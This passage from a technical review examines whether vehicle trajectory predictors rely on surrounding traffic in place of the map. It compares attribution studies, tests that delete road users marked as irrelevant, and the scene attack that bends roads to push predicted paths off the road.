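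In the second failure, "blindfold", the model puts too much weight on one or a few polylines. When tested at its own site, the German roundabout copy relied so heavily on the target's past track that it missed the possibility that the vehicle would continue left around the roundabout. The past track was a proxy cue, and it led to this failure without any contribution from surrounding traffic.

The third, "Disregard", comes closest to the suspected link between traffic and off-road predictions. When the copy trained at intersection GL was tested on a turning vehicle at intersection MA, it gave little weight to the road border on the vehicle's right and a lot to an irrelevant vehicle at the upper right of the scene. It correctly predicted the turn, but the predicted path left the lane.

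This case is suggestive, but it is one scene that the researchers picked to illustrate a failure. Their picture shades inputs by absolute value, so an input that improved the prediction looks the same as one that made it worse. The irrelevant vehicle may have caused the predicted path to leave the lane, or it may have had a large score for some other reason. Deleting the vehicle and checking whether the path returned to the lane would have helped distinguish these explanations.

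### Opposite rankings

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) also found that the target's own past contributed most to prediction accuracy, but they found that surrounding road users contributed almost nothing. They used Shapley values to measure these contributions in several predictors, including Trajectron++, which handles both vehicles and pedestrians. They removed the target's history by replacing it with a stationary track, and removed a neighbour by cutting its link to the target inside the network.

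On nuScenes, the most helpful neighbour in each scene contributed almost nothing to the prediction on average, about as much as a random road user added to the scene. When Makansi and colleagues removed all the neighbours, the average and final errors of Trajectron++ stayed at 0.49 and 0.77 metres. The method can detect interaction when there is some, since removing the other players and the ball from recordings of basketball games raised the final error of Trajectron++ by 69%.

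These results are evidence that Trajectron++ does not copy neighbours heavily on nuScenes. However, they average over vehicles and pedestrians, and pedestrians have less reason to follow one another along a lane. Makansi and colleagues also did not score the map's contribution, so their ranking doesn't show whether the map matters more than traffic.

*Traj-Explainer* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the reverse of the VectorNet ranking. Its predictor uses diffusion, which generates outputs by gradually removing noise from random numbers. On the Waymo data, the map had the highest Shapley value, followed by traffic signs, surrounding road users and, last, the target's own history. Liu and colleagues suggest that map and history are partly redundant, so one can score low when the other already provides the information.

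A separate comparison also suggests that the map matters more to prediction than neighbouring road users do. The full predictor had an average error of 0.850 metres, measured with a version of minADE that scores all the road users in a scene together. The error rose to 1.025 metres without the component that processes neighbours, and to 1.245 metres without the one that processes the map.

The ranking of the inputs changed from scene to scene. The map dominated in the lane-keeping example, while in a stop-start scene the neighbours, signs and map all mattered more than history. History scored very high in the turning example, which Liu and colleagues attribute to breaks in the map's lines at turns. If that is typical, predictors may rely on the map less in turns than they do on average, and turns are where continuing the past motion is most likely to take the predicted path off the road.

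| Study | Predictor and data | How it removes inputs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | VectorNet, INTERACTION | Gradual change to zeros and random noise | History, neighbours, map |
| Makansi and colleagues | Trajectron++, nuScenes | Stationary target, deleted neighbours | History, then neighbours near zero; map not scored |
| Liu and colleagues | Traj-Explainer, Waymo | Stationary target, deleted neighbours, signs and map | Map, signs, neighbours, history |

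The length of the prediction could account for much of the difference between the first and last rows. Both predictors use one second of history, but VectorNet predicted three seconds ahead and Traj-Explainer eight. At 36 km/h, a vehicle travels 30 metres in three seconds and 80 metres in eight. On a gentle bend with a radius of 200 metres, the lane curves away from a straight line by 2.25 metres over the first distance and by 16 metres over the second. A predictor that extends the vehicle's past motion in a straight line may therefore be accurate enough over three seconds but not over eight.

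The training data also differ. Each VectorNet copy was trained on a single site, where the map is always the same, so it helps distinguish one vehicle's path from another's only through the vehicle's position on it. The Waymo recordings cover many roads, so a predictor trained on them gains more from using the map.

An input's score also depends on how it is removed. Replacing a neighbour's position with random noise puts the vehicle in an absurd place, which can spoil the prediction even if the network normally makes little use of neighbours. Deleting the neighbour leaves an ordinary scene with less traffic, so the noise baseline could give surrounding vehicles a larger share. The studies also combine the scores differently. The 28% for VectorNet covers all surrounding vehicles together, while Makansi and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, count only the most influential neighbour in each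 scene.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on the same model and scene. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. A traffic version would be a model that predicts the lower of two speeds, the leading car's 10 m/s and the 30 m/s that the bend would allow. With a baseline of zero for both speeds, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the leading car, because its speed remains the lower one as both inputs increase proportionally from zero to their actual values. Shapley values give half the credit to each input, because the output stays at zero until both have their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

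Because of these differences, the percentages cannot be compared directly. No study here computes both kinds of score for the same predictor on the same data, so we don't know how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

### More recent attribution work

More recent studies have mostly addressed other questions. Jost and colleagues compute Shapley values for individual surrounding vehicles, but do not measure how much predictions depend on traffic versus the map. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a model that plans the car's own path from camera images, so map and history are not separate inputs. It compares by eye which parts of the images influence two versions of the model.

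*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) comes closer to addressing proxy cues, though it too studies a planner. The planner, GTRS, scores a fixed list of candidate paths on criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and keeping to the lane. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. It then traced how the features associated with following a car ahead affect each score.

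These features strongly affected all of the scores, even those for drivable area and lane keeping, where one might expect less effect than on the collision score. The paper's explanation is that a car in front naturally shows a safe path. So in this planner, a leading car counts as evidence about where the road is. The analysis doesn't show how the planner scores a path when the leading car and the road disagree.

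### Removing or shrinking the map

A more direct approach is to remove information and see how the prediction changes, though the results need careful interpretation. For example, *HiMAP* (2026) tested QCNet, a predictor that uses attention, by removing the identity labels that link a vehicle's detections over time, so QCNet could no longer tell which past positions belonged to which vehicle. On Argoverse 2, its final error for the best of six paths rose from 1.29 to 3.23 metres and its miss rate from 16% to 52%.

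QCNet's collapse probably exaggerates how much predictors depend on tracked history. The predictor in *HiMAP*, designed to work without identity labels, still beat most of the published predictors on the benchmark, so much of the information was evidently recoverable from the unlabelled positions. *HiMAP* attributes QCNet's collapse to distribution shift. Removing the map from a predictor that always had one in training could exaggerate its reliance on the map in the same way.

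*Recall to Predict* (2026) varied the amount of map its predictor received, using 128, 256 or 512 map polylines per scene. The average error for the best of six paths was 0.713, 0.669 and 0.710 metres respectively. Doubling the polylines to 256 reduced the error, but doubling them again undid nearly all of the gain. The paper hypothesises that distant lanes act as noise and draw attention away from the nearby ones that matter.

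The most informative test for proxy cues removes part of the map while leaving the traffic in place. *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (Lu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to a predictor called GNeVA. GNeVA first estimates a probability distribution over where the target vehicle will be at the end of the prediction, then fills in the path. It processes the map and the surrounding vehicles in separate attention modules, partly to avoid spurious correlations. In one roundabout scene, the researchers removed all lanes beyond a set radius around the target.

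With a map radius of zero, GNeVA had no map, and its predicted end points clustered around the past track of the nearest vehicle that could be leading the target. At 5 metres, the map covered only the lane section that the target was in and the one before. The left edge of this section curved slightly left and the right edge slightly right, and the predicted end points spread out. At 10 metres, the map also covered the lane ahead, and the end points clustered around the leading vehicle's track again. The researchers also tried 20 and 50 metres, and concluded that GNeVA has learned to attend only to the lanes it needs and does not overfit to past motion.

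The test shows that a predictor trained with a map can rely on a leading vehicle when the map is missing. The map also affects the prediction, since the end points spread out and gathered again while the traffic stayed the same. But the leading vehicle had driven along the lane the target was expected to take, so at 10 metres and beyond GNeVA could have been using the lane, the vehicle or both.

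## Do predictors respond to vehicles that do not matter?

A more direct way to test whether a predictor relies on surrounding traffic is to delete the road users that a human driver would ignore and run it again. If the target vehicle would have taken the same path without them, the prediction should stay the same. If it changes, the predictor was using them for something other than interaction, possibly as a proxy for the lane layout.

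A network's attention weights are a poor guide to which vehicles matter, although reading them would be quicker than deleting vehicles. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, compared the two methods on a planner called PlanT 2.0 in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They removed objects one at a time and recorded which removals changed the planned speed or path. Some of these objects had low attention weights, and some objects with high weights had little or no effect on the plan. The weights were a good guide on straight roads with one lane in each direction, but a less reliable one on multi-lane roads and at intersections.

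### Deciding which road users matter

The deletion test comes from Roelofs and colleagues, who had people label the Waymo validation scenes. The labellers watched 20-second segments and marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian that would influence a human driver. The cameras were on the self-driving car, so the labels apply only to that car, which is the target vehicle in all these tests.

Deleting a road user that does matter would spoil the test, so labellers were told to mark as relevant anyone they were unsure about. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if at least one of them marked it. Even so, only 13% of road users were relevant on average. These were an average of 28 metres from the car, compared with 49 metres for all road users. The labellers often disagreed about borderline cases, and 24% of the relevant road users were marked by only one person.

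Roelofs and colleagues then made four altered versions of the scenes. The first removes every irrelevant road user, and the second removes every relevant one. The third removes a random selection of irrelevant road users, equal in number to the relevant ones in the scene. The fourth removes everything stationary, such as parked cars. The team tested six versions of three predictors (MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer), all of which receive a detailed map, and scored them by minADE for the best of six paths.

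### What changed after the deletions

In one scene, the self-driving car turned right at a junction. SceneTransformer predicted the turn with an error of 0.282 metres. After Roelofs and colleagues deleted the irrelevant road users, the model no longer predicted the right turn, and its error rose to 4.17 metres.

Such large changes were uncommon. In most scenes the error changed by 0.1 metres or less, but in a small share it changed by more than a metre, and occasionally by as much as 8 metres. These are the results for the three predictors trained only on the self-driving car's path, in metres:

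| Predictor | Error, full scene | Error, irrelevant road users deleted | Average change per scene, up or down | Change as share of original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |

The average error rose by 3 to 6%, while the typical change in a single scene was 26 to 38% of the original error. These figures differ because the deletions often improved the prediction. For MultiPath++, the error fell in 43% of scenes, which offset most of the increases in other scenes. The larger percentages, which Roelofs and colleagues emphasise, measure how much the predictions changed, not how much worse they became.

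The predictors distinguished relevant from irrelevant road users to some extent. Averaged over the six versions, deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres per scene, and deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051 metres. Deleting all the irrelevant ones, which are far more numerous, changed it by 0.131 metres, nearly as much as deleting the relevant ones.

Part of this sensitivity probably comes from distribution shift. A scene with nearly all its traffic removed is unusual, and the predictions changed more when the deletions removed a larger share of the road users. Overfitting seems to contribute too. When Roelofs and colleagues trained a version of MultiPath++ on a tenth of the data, the change per scene was 37% of the original error, compared with 25% when they used all the data. Randomly leaving stationary road users out of the training scenes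 reduced the change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. It also reduced the error on full scenes from 0.900 to 0.819 metres.

Later researchers have reused the labels. *Curb Your Attention* (2024), for instance, used them to measure the effect of a new training method. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used them to build a harder test. They held back the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, trained on the rest, then deleted the irrelevant road users from the held-back scenes. The final error of four predictors was 21 to 27% higher on these edited scenes than on ordinary ones.

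But the final error of a simple baseline also rose, by 12%, although it receives neither the map nor the other road users. The deletions cannot affect this baseline, so the held-back scenes must be harder to predict for other reasons. Perhaps half of the rise for the four predictors is therefore unrelated to the deletions.

### Were the deleted road users really irrelevant?

The test assumes that the car would have driven the same path without the deleted road users. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to doubt this. The labels leave out indirect effects, such as a pedestrian who makes a cyclist swerve into the car's way. The labellers also judged road users one at a time, while the test deletes them in groups. In the paper's simulations of pedestrians, a person often changed course when more than two individually irrelevant neighbours disappeared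 together. If the same happens in traffic, the test may count a correct change in a predictor's output as an error.

The labels can also mark road users as important when they are not. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes an example from a different dataset. Human labellers marked a car that stopped before a junction and gave way as important, but adding it to an otherwise empty scene did not change the self-driving software's planned path. These mistakes do less harm to the deletion test, because they keep a few irrelevant road users in the scene.

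Rahimi and colleagues tested six predictors in a simulation, where they could rerun a scene without a given neighbour and see what the person did. The predictors' errors in estimating a neighbour's effect were about a tenth as large for irrelevant neighbours as for relevant ones. The researchers concluded that predictors already handle irrelevant neighbours fairly well, and that the bigger weakness is underestimating the effect of relevant ones, especially those that act indirectly.

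This is good evidence that predictors do not respond strongly to every bystander, but the test was easier than the one on Waymo. The simulated scenes had an average of only 1.3 irrelevant pedestrians, and Rahimi and colleagues removed one at a time. The scenes were also set in open space, where nobody follows a lane, so a predictor could not use a neighbour's path in place of a map.

### Helpful and harmful vehicles

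Jost and colleagues use Shapley values to score each surrounding road user. A leave-one-out test would miss some road users that matter. In an example from Lusvarghi and colleagues, a car waits to turn left while two others approach, and removing either approaching car changes nothing because the other still blocks the turn.

Jost and colleagues score predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the predictor gives a higher probability to the path the target actually took. They call a road user that lowers this score a "Super Agent" and one that raises it a "Confounding Agent", though a Confounding Agent need not be a confounder in the sense of a common cause.

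They then run an insertion test, which starts with no surrounding road users and adds them one by one, from the most helpful to the most harmful. For QEANet, a predictor trained on nuScenes, the error falls as helpful road users are added, then rises as harmful ones are added. The rise is much smaller on the scenes QEANet was trained on than on new ones, which suggests that the predictor has overfitted to irrelevant details of the traffic.

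The table gives minADE in metres for five predictors at three points of this test. The nuScenes figures are for the best of ten paths, and errors on the two datasets are not comparable. The last column gives the share of the benefit from helpful road users that is lost when harmful ones are also present.

| Predictor | Data | All road users | Helpful ones only | None | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
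| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 | 59% |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 | 46% |
| BeTop | Waymo, pairs of vehicles | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 | 25% |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 | 3% |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 | 3% |

On nuScenes, harmful road users cancel about half of what the helpful ones contribute. For MTR and EDA they cancel almost nothing, and the 0.005-metre difference for MTR is well within the variation between its training runs. However, Jost and colleagues analysed these two predictors only on scenes with at most 24 road users, to save computing time. Busier scenes have more irrelevant traffic, so the harm there may be greater.

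Jost and colleagues think surrounding traffic seems to add so little to accuracy because of cancellation. Cancellation does not explain the near-zero score that Makansi and colleagues found on nuScenes, since they counted only the most helpful neighbour in each scene. Trajectron++ probably made less use of its neighbours than QEANet does.

### How much of the gain is hindsight?

Some of the drop in QEANet's error from 1.053 to 0.961 metres may come from how Jost and colleagues selected the helpful vehicles, because they checked each one against the target's actual path. The drop may therefore overstate how much a predictor could improve by ignoring harmful vehicles.

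Suppose a scene has 20 irrelevant cars, and each shifts the prediction slightly, randomly raising or lowering the error by 1 centimetre (these numbers are invented). With all 20 present, the effects cancel on average. Someone who knows the true path can keep only the ten or so cars that happened to reduce the error, which lowers it by about 10 centimetres. QEANet's gain is roughly this size, but no car in the example is consistently harmful, and no predictor could know in advance which ones to ignore.

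The training runs suggest that much of QEANet's gain is of this kind. When Jost and colleagues ran one trained copy five times with different random seeds, most road users were helpful every time or harmful every time. When they trained five copies from different seeds, which road users were helpful varied between copies almost as much as chance would predict. With even odds, chance alone would make only one road user in 16 helpful to all five copies or harmful to all five. A vehicle whose position or movement was misleading should have been harmful to most of the copies.

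The harm to any single copy is still real, because its error in that scene is higher with the vehicle present. It is unknown how much of the 0.092 metres a better predictor could recover. One could choose the helpful vehicles using one trained copy and measure the gain on another, but Jost and colleagues do not report such a test. The comparison between all road users and none involves no selection, and it shows a benefit from traffic of 6% for QEANet and 22% for MTR. However, running a predictor without any traffic is itself a distribution shift, which may exaggerate both figures.

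Jost and colleagues also compared five copies of MTR with the human labels. Relevant road users were only slightly more likely than chance to be helpful, and the results for irrelevant ones matched chance. The researchers conclude that the predictor does not prioritise the road users that matter.

The result for irrelevant road users is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison counts only whether an effect is helpful or harmful, not how large it is. An irrelevant car would have almost no effect on a very good predictor, and the sign of a tiny effect is random. But some of the effects on MTR were large. Irrelevant road users that were harmful in all five copies raised the negative log-likelihood by more than 4 on average, while relevant ones that were helpful in all five lowered it by only about 0.5.

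The deletion test gives more favourable results. Deleting the irrelevant road users changed MTR's error, up or down, by an average of 12.7% per scene, while deleting the relevant ones changed it by 61.7%. For EDA, the figures were 17.0% and 72.7%. Irrelevant road users are several times more numerous, so the difference per road user is even larger. Both predictors are thus much more sensitive to relevant traffic, though they do not always use it to improve the prediction.

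### Compressing the traffic

To make predictors ignore unhelpful traffic, Jost and colleagues add a conditional information bottleneck, a module that restricts how much information about the surrounding road users the network can pass on. The method comes from chemistry, where *Conditional Graph Information Bottleneck for Molecular Relational Learning* (Lee, Hyun and colleagues, 2023) used it to find the part of a molecule that matters when it is paired with a particular second molecule, such as a solvent. For example, a group of atoms that makes a molecule less soluble in water may make no difference in oil. Jost and colleagues replace the molecule with the surrounding road users and the solvent with the target vehicle.

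With $a$ for the traffic's motion, $h$ for the target's history and $z$ for its future path, the module learns a compressed version $T$ of the traffic that minimises

$$-I(z; T \mid h) + \beta\, I(a; T \mid h).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The left term rewards $T$ for information about the future path that the target's history does not already provide. The right term penalizes every detail of the traffic that $T$ keeps, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Lee and colleagues compress the traffic information by adding random noise to the network's internal features, so that only information useful enough to protect from the noise gets through. The method does not need labels for which road users are relevant.

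The gains were small, and not every predictor improved. In the main benchmark results, the error fell from 0.673 to 0.664 metres for MTR, from 0.654 to 0.640 for EDA and from 1.053 to 1.042 for QEANet. It rose from 0.948 to 0.985 for LAformer and from 0.988 to 1.018 for BeTop. Jost and colleagues suggest that LAformer benefits less because it focuses on selecting lanes and so uses traffic less. But in their own results, removing all traffic raises LAformer's error by about as much as QEANet's, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

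The bottleneck also made predictions steadier. When the researchers added the lower level of noise to the recorded positions, the bottleneck reduced the change in LAformer's error from 1.06% to 0.35%. For MTR, the change after deleting irrelevant road users fell from 12.7% to 11.6%, and the change after deleting relevant ones fell from 61.7% to 58.1%. EDA also became less sensitive to both groups. The ratio between the two sensitivities hardly changed, so the bottleneck mostly made these predictors respond less to all traffic.

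Jost and colleagues similarly conclude that the bottleneck does not teach a predictor to tell relevant road users from irrelevant ones. With the bottleneck, the MTR copies still disagreed about which road users were helpful, and relevant road users were no more likely to be among the helpful ones. The relevant road users that did help in every copy helped more than before, with an average effect of about 3 instead of 0.5. QEANet improved nearly as much when it received no traffic data, so its gain did not come from using traffic better.

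The module might still change how much the predictor relies on traffic relative to the map, because it compresses only the traffic. In the worked example, where lane and neighbours always agree, even a small penalty on traffic information would favour the solution that puts all the weight on the lane. But the formula accounts for the target's history and not the lane layout, so it also rewards $T$ for information about the lane that the map already contains. Which effect is stronger would depend on how the network is trained, and Jost and colleagues did not measure reliance on the map.

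### Traffic as evidence of where the road is

Among these studies, only Roelofs and colleagues connect their results to the road layout. They suggest that predictors may infer the drivable area from irrelevant road users instead of from the map. Parked cars and queues on side roads show where the road runs, even when they don't affect how anyone drives.

The evidence from Roelofs and colleagues is a few of the scenes with the largest changes. In one, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road after the irrelevant road users were removed. In another, SceneTransformer predicted a right turn that was far too wide, which they tentatively attribute to the loss of stationary vehicles on the crossing road. One would expect such errors from a predictor that uses traffic as a proxy cue, but overfitting or an unfamiliar, empty scene could also produce them.

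In the scene with the wide turn, the deletion also led SceneTransformer to predict a path it had previously missed, straight ahead, which the car actually took. The scene's minADE therefore improved despite the implausible turn.

Neither Roelofs and colleagues nor Jost and colleagues report an off-road rate, so it is unknown whether deleting traffic makes predicted paths leave the road more often. The nuScenes maps mark the drivable area, so researchers could measure this rate for QEANet and LAformer.

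Both studies also leave the map unchanged. Deleting vehicles removes the traffic cue but never makes it contradict the lane layout. A predictor might rely on the map when the road is empty, yet still predict that a vehicle will follow the cars ahead when they go straight and the vehicle's own lane bends.

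## What happens when the road ahead is bent?

The scene attack, devised by Bahari and colleagues, changes the map instead of deleting vehicles. It bends the road ahead of the target vehicle in a recorded scene to test whether the predicted path stays on the road. On ordinary recordings, a predictor that mostly continues the target's past motion can score almost as well as one that follows the lane. If the road starts to bend just in front of the vehicle, only the lane-following predictor's path stays on the road.

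### Shifting the road sideways

The attack first moves and rotates the scene so that the target vehicle is at the origin and faces along the $x$ axis. For each point of the lane layout, $s_x$ is then the distance ahead of the vehicle and $s_y$ the distance to the side. The attack changes only the second number:

$$\tilde{s} = (s_x,\; s_y + f(s_x - b))$$

The function $f$ gives the road its new shape, and $b$ is the distance ahead of the vehicle at which the bend begins, set to 5 metres in all the experiments. Since $f$ is zero for negative inputs, the road before the bend doesn't change. All points at the same distance ahead shift by the same amount, so neighbouring lanes stay side by side and connected lanes stay connected. The attack then rotates the scene back to its original position. It also works for predictors that take the map as an image, because it can shift pixels in the same way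 as lane points.

Bahari and colleagues apply the same shift to the lane layout $S$, the motion of the surrounding vehicles $a$ and the target's history $h$. If a car 30 metres ahead drove straight along its lane in the recording, its track now curves with the lane, so the traffic still matches the map. The target's history lies behind the border, where the shift is zero, so it doesn't change. *Stay on Track* (2023), a later paper on preventing off-road predictions, describes the attack as adding turns in front of the vehicle while leaving its motion history unchanged.

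The attack uses three road shapes. The simplest is a single bend, which Bahari and colleagues call a smooth turn. With $x$ as the distance past the border, its formula is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x < 0 \\ \alpha_2 x^{\alpha_3} & 0 \le x \le \alpha_1 \\ \alpha_2\alpha_1^{\alpha_3} + \alpha_2\alpha_3\alpha_1^{\alpha_3-1}(x-\alpha_1) & x > \alpha_1 \end{cases}$$

The road curves over the first $\alpha_1$ metres, then continues straight in its new direction, with no kink where the two parts meet. The other two parameters control how sharply it curves.

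A double turn subtracts a second copy of the same bend that starts $\beta_2$ metres later:

$$f_{\text{double}}(x) = f(x) - f(x - \beta_2)$$

The second bend cancels the change of direction, so the road ends up parallel to its old course but displaced to one side. The third shape is a ripple road, which weaves:

$$f_{\text{ripple}}(x) = \gamma_1\bigl(1 - \cos(2\pi\gamma_2 x)\bigr)$$

It moves aside by up to $2\gamma_1$ metres and comes back, and repeats this every $1/\gamma_2$ metres.

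### A worked example

Bahari and colleagues illustrate the smooth turn with the parameters (10, 0.002, 3). A car at 9 m/s travels 27 metres during the three seconds of the prediction. If the border is at 5 metres, the point 27 metres ahead on the target's lane is 22 metres past the border.

Over the first 10 of those metres, the road moves sideways by $0.002 \times 10^3 = 2$ metres. Its slope is then $0.002 \times 3 \times 10^2 = 0.6$, or 0.6 metres sideways for every metre forward, which is an angle of 31 degrees. Over the remaining 12 metres it moves another 7.2 metres, for a total shift of 9.2 metres.

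A prediction that continues straight ahead therefore ends 9.2 metres from the centre of the target's lane. On a road with one 4-metre lane in each direction, the edges of the road are 2 metres and 6 metres from that centre, so the prediction ends off the road whichever way the road bends.

Shifting points only sideways also narrows the road. Where the road runs at 31 degrees to its old direction, a lane that was 3.84 metres wide shrinks to 3.3 metres, measured at right angles to the lane. This makes a predicted path slightly more likely to leave the road, but the effect is small compared with an error of several metres.

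### The speed limit

A sharp bend in front of a fast car may be impossible to drive, and then a prediction that leaves the road would be reasonable. To avoid this, Bahari and colleagues calculate the highest speed at which a car can take the bend without sliding:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}$$

Here $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road, which they set to 0.7, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $R$ is the radius of the tightest part of the new road. For a road with the shape $y = f(x)$, the radius at each point is

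$$R = \frac{(1 + f'(x)^2)^{3/2}}{|f''(x)|}$$

In the worked example, the radius falls to its minimum of about 12.7 metres shortly before the end of the curve, which gives a speed limit of 9.3 m/s, or 34 km/h. The table shows the results of the same formulas for the parameters that Bahari and colleagues use to illustrate each shape.

| Road shape | Parameters | Sideways shift 27 m ahead | Tightest radius | Speed limit |
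|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth turn | 10, 0.002, 3 | 9.2 m | 12.7 m | 9.3 m/s |
| Double turn | 10, 0.002, 3, 10 | 6.0 m | 8.3 m | 7.6 m/s |
| Ripple road | 6, 0.017 | 10.2 m | 14.6 m | 10.0 m/s |

If the target's recorded speed is above the limit, the attack slows its history down. A car at 14 m/s covers 28 metres in the two seconds of history. For the smooth turn, the attack would compress this to about 19 metres, so the predictor would receive the track of a car already slow enough for the bend.

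This guarantees that a car can drive the bend, but not that the scene is typical. At the limit, the car corners at a sideways acceleration of 0.7 g, much harder than most people drive. A human driver would usually approach such a bend more slowly.

Bahari and colleagues check the limit with a rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane. It uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the next few seconds of driving using a simple model of how a car moves. In scenes where the recorded speed was too high, the rule-based model left the road in 3% of cases at that speed and 1% after slowing. The figures for LaneGCN were 92% and 85%, so excessive speed explains only a small part of its failures.

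### Searching for the worst road

For each scene, the attack looks for the road that makes a particular predictor fail as badly as possible. It works as follows:

1. Choose one of the three shapes and a set of parameters.
2. Bend the road and move the vehicles with it.
3. Slow the vehicles' past motion if the speed limit requires it.
4. Run the predictor on the altered scene.
5. Calculate $m$, the share of predicted points that are off the new road, and the loss $(1-m)^2$.
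6. Keep the road if its loss is the lowest so far, and start again.

The loss is 1 if the whole path is on the road and 0 if the whole path is off it. The search stops after 60 rounds. The search uses only the predictor's output, so it works on any predictor.

The main experiments use brute force, trying each parameter setting in a fixed list. Bahari and colleagues also tried three methods that choose each new road based on the results of earlier ones. Against LaneGCN, these reached hard off-road rates of 40 to 45%, compared with 66% for brute force, and took three to six times as long. They attribute this to the larger search space, since the three methods searched a continuous range of parameters instead of a short list. The off-road rate therefore depends on the search method as well as the predictor.

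The hard off-road rate, computed after the search, is the share of scenes in which at least one of the roads tried leads to at least one predicted point off the road. A rate of 66% means that the attack found such a road for two thirds of the scenes, not that the predictor leaves the road on two thirds of bends.

### How often the predictors left the road

Bahari and colleagues attacked LaneGCN and two other learned predictors, all from 2020, on scenes from the first Argoverse dataset. WIMP applies attention to the map and uses a graph for interactions between vehicles. DATF's training includes an extra term to encourage predictions that stay on the road. These are their hard off-road rates, as published in 2022:

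| Predictor | Original scenes | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple road | Worst of all shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| DATF | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The failures involved more than a single point over the kerb. LaneGCN's soft off-road rate after the full search was 23%. Given how often its paths left the road, this means that about a third of each such path was outside on average, or ten of its 30 points. For DATF, about half of the path was outside.

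DATF had the highest off-road rates even though its training was meant to keep its predictions on the road. The comparison if anything favors DATF and WIMP, because only these two are scored on their predicted path closest to the true one.

The zeros for the lane follower show that the altered roads were drivable and that the map contained enough information to stay on them. The lane follower stays on the road because its designers programmed it to follow the lane, so the zeros don't show that it is a better predictor in ordinary traffic.

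Some scenes are nearly impossible to attack, for example because the target vehicle is standing still. When Bahari and colleagues left these out, the worst-case rates rose to 81% for LaneGCN, 82% for WIMP and 99% for DATF.

Leaving out easy scenes may not fully explain this increase. LaneGCN's rate on smooth turns rose from 40% to 65%, which would require removing at least 38% of the scenes if removal alone caused the rise. If DATF never failed in those scenes either, removing them would have raised its worst-case rate from 82% to more than 100%. Either DATF often left the road in scenes that were supposedly almost impossible to attack, or the two sets of results differ in some other way. The rates for the full set of scenes are therefore safer to cite.

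### Do the same roads defeat other predictors?

This kind of search might find quirks of one network that have little to do with roads. To test this, Bahari and colleagues took the altered scenes that made one predictor's trajectories leave the road and ran the other predictors on them. The table gives the hard off-road rates.

| Scenes that defeated | LaneGCN | WIMP | DATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 100% | 61% | 82% |
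| WIMP | 63% | 100% | 82% |
| DATF | 44% | 46% | 100% |

Of the roads that made LaneGCN fail, 61% also made WIMP fail, although the search had not targeted WIMP. WIMP's failure rate was only slightly higher, at 63%, when the attack searched for the worst roads for WIMP itself. However, the stored scenes are harder than average, because they exclude every scene in which the attack could not make LaneGCN fail. The roads that made DATF fail caused fewer failures in the other models, probably because DATF fails so easily that its set includes many roads the others can handle.

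The transfer results suggest that the search exploits a weakness the predictors share, not just the details of one network. All three were trained on the same dataset, so the weakness may come from its recordings.

Bahari and colleagues also tried a variation on the attack in which they altered the map so that lanes merge, and the hard off-road rate was 14%. In another variation, they kept the bends but counted collisions with other vehicles instead of off-road points. The collision rate rose from 0.55% on the original scenes to 1.68%, a much smaller increase in percentage points than for off-road predictions.

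A predictor can also fail without leaving the road. In one altered scene, the predicted path made a sudden, abnormal lane change but stayed in the drivable area, so it did not add to the off-road rate.

### Left bends and right bends

To see which roads are hardest, Bahari and colleagues gradually changed the parameters for 100 random scenes. The predictors left the road more often as the bends became sharper, and more often on left bends than on right bends. Bahari and colleagues suggest that the difference between left and right could be due to biases in the dataset. For instance, a predictor that had seen fewer left bends in training might follow them less well.

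Geometry could also contribute, because traffic in the Argoverse recordings drives on the right. When the road bends left, a predicted path that goes straight ahead soon crosses the nearby right-hand edge. When the road bends right, the path first crosses the oncoming lanes, which count as drivable.

Suppose a predictor in the worked example ignores the bend and places 30 points in a straight line over 27 metres, on the road with one 4-metre lane in each direction. On a left bend, the path leaves the road 15 metres ahead, where the road has shifted by 2 metres. On a right bend, it leaves the road about 22 metres ahead, where the road has shifted by 6 metres. The prediction therefore has 14 points off the road on the left bend but only six on the right. On gentler bends, it might leave the road only when the bend is to the left.

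Some of the asymmetry could therefore appear even if a predictor followed left and right bends equally badly. A test on one-way roads with the target in the middle lane would help separate the two explanations, because the road would extend equally far on both sides.

### Looking for similar roads on real maps

The three shapes come from formulas, so Bahari and colleagues checked whether similar roads exist. They took maps of four places from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and cut 20,000 random 200-by-200-metre squares from each. They list the places as New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico, though the coordinates they give for the last are in Mexico City.

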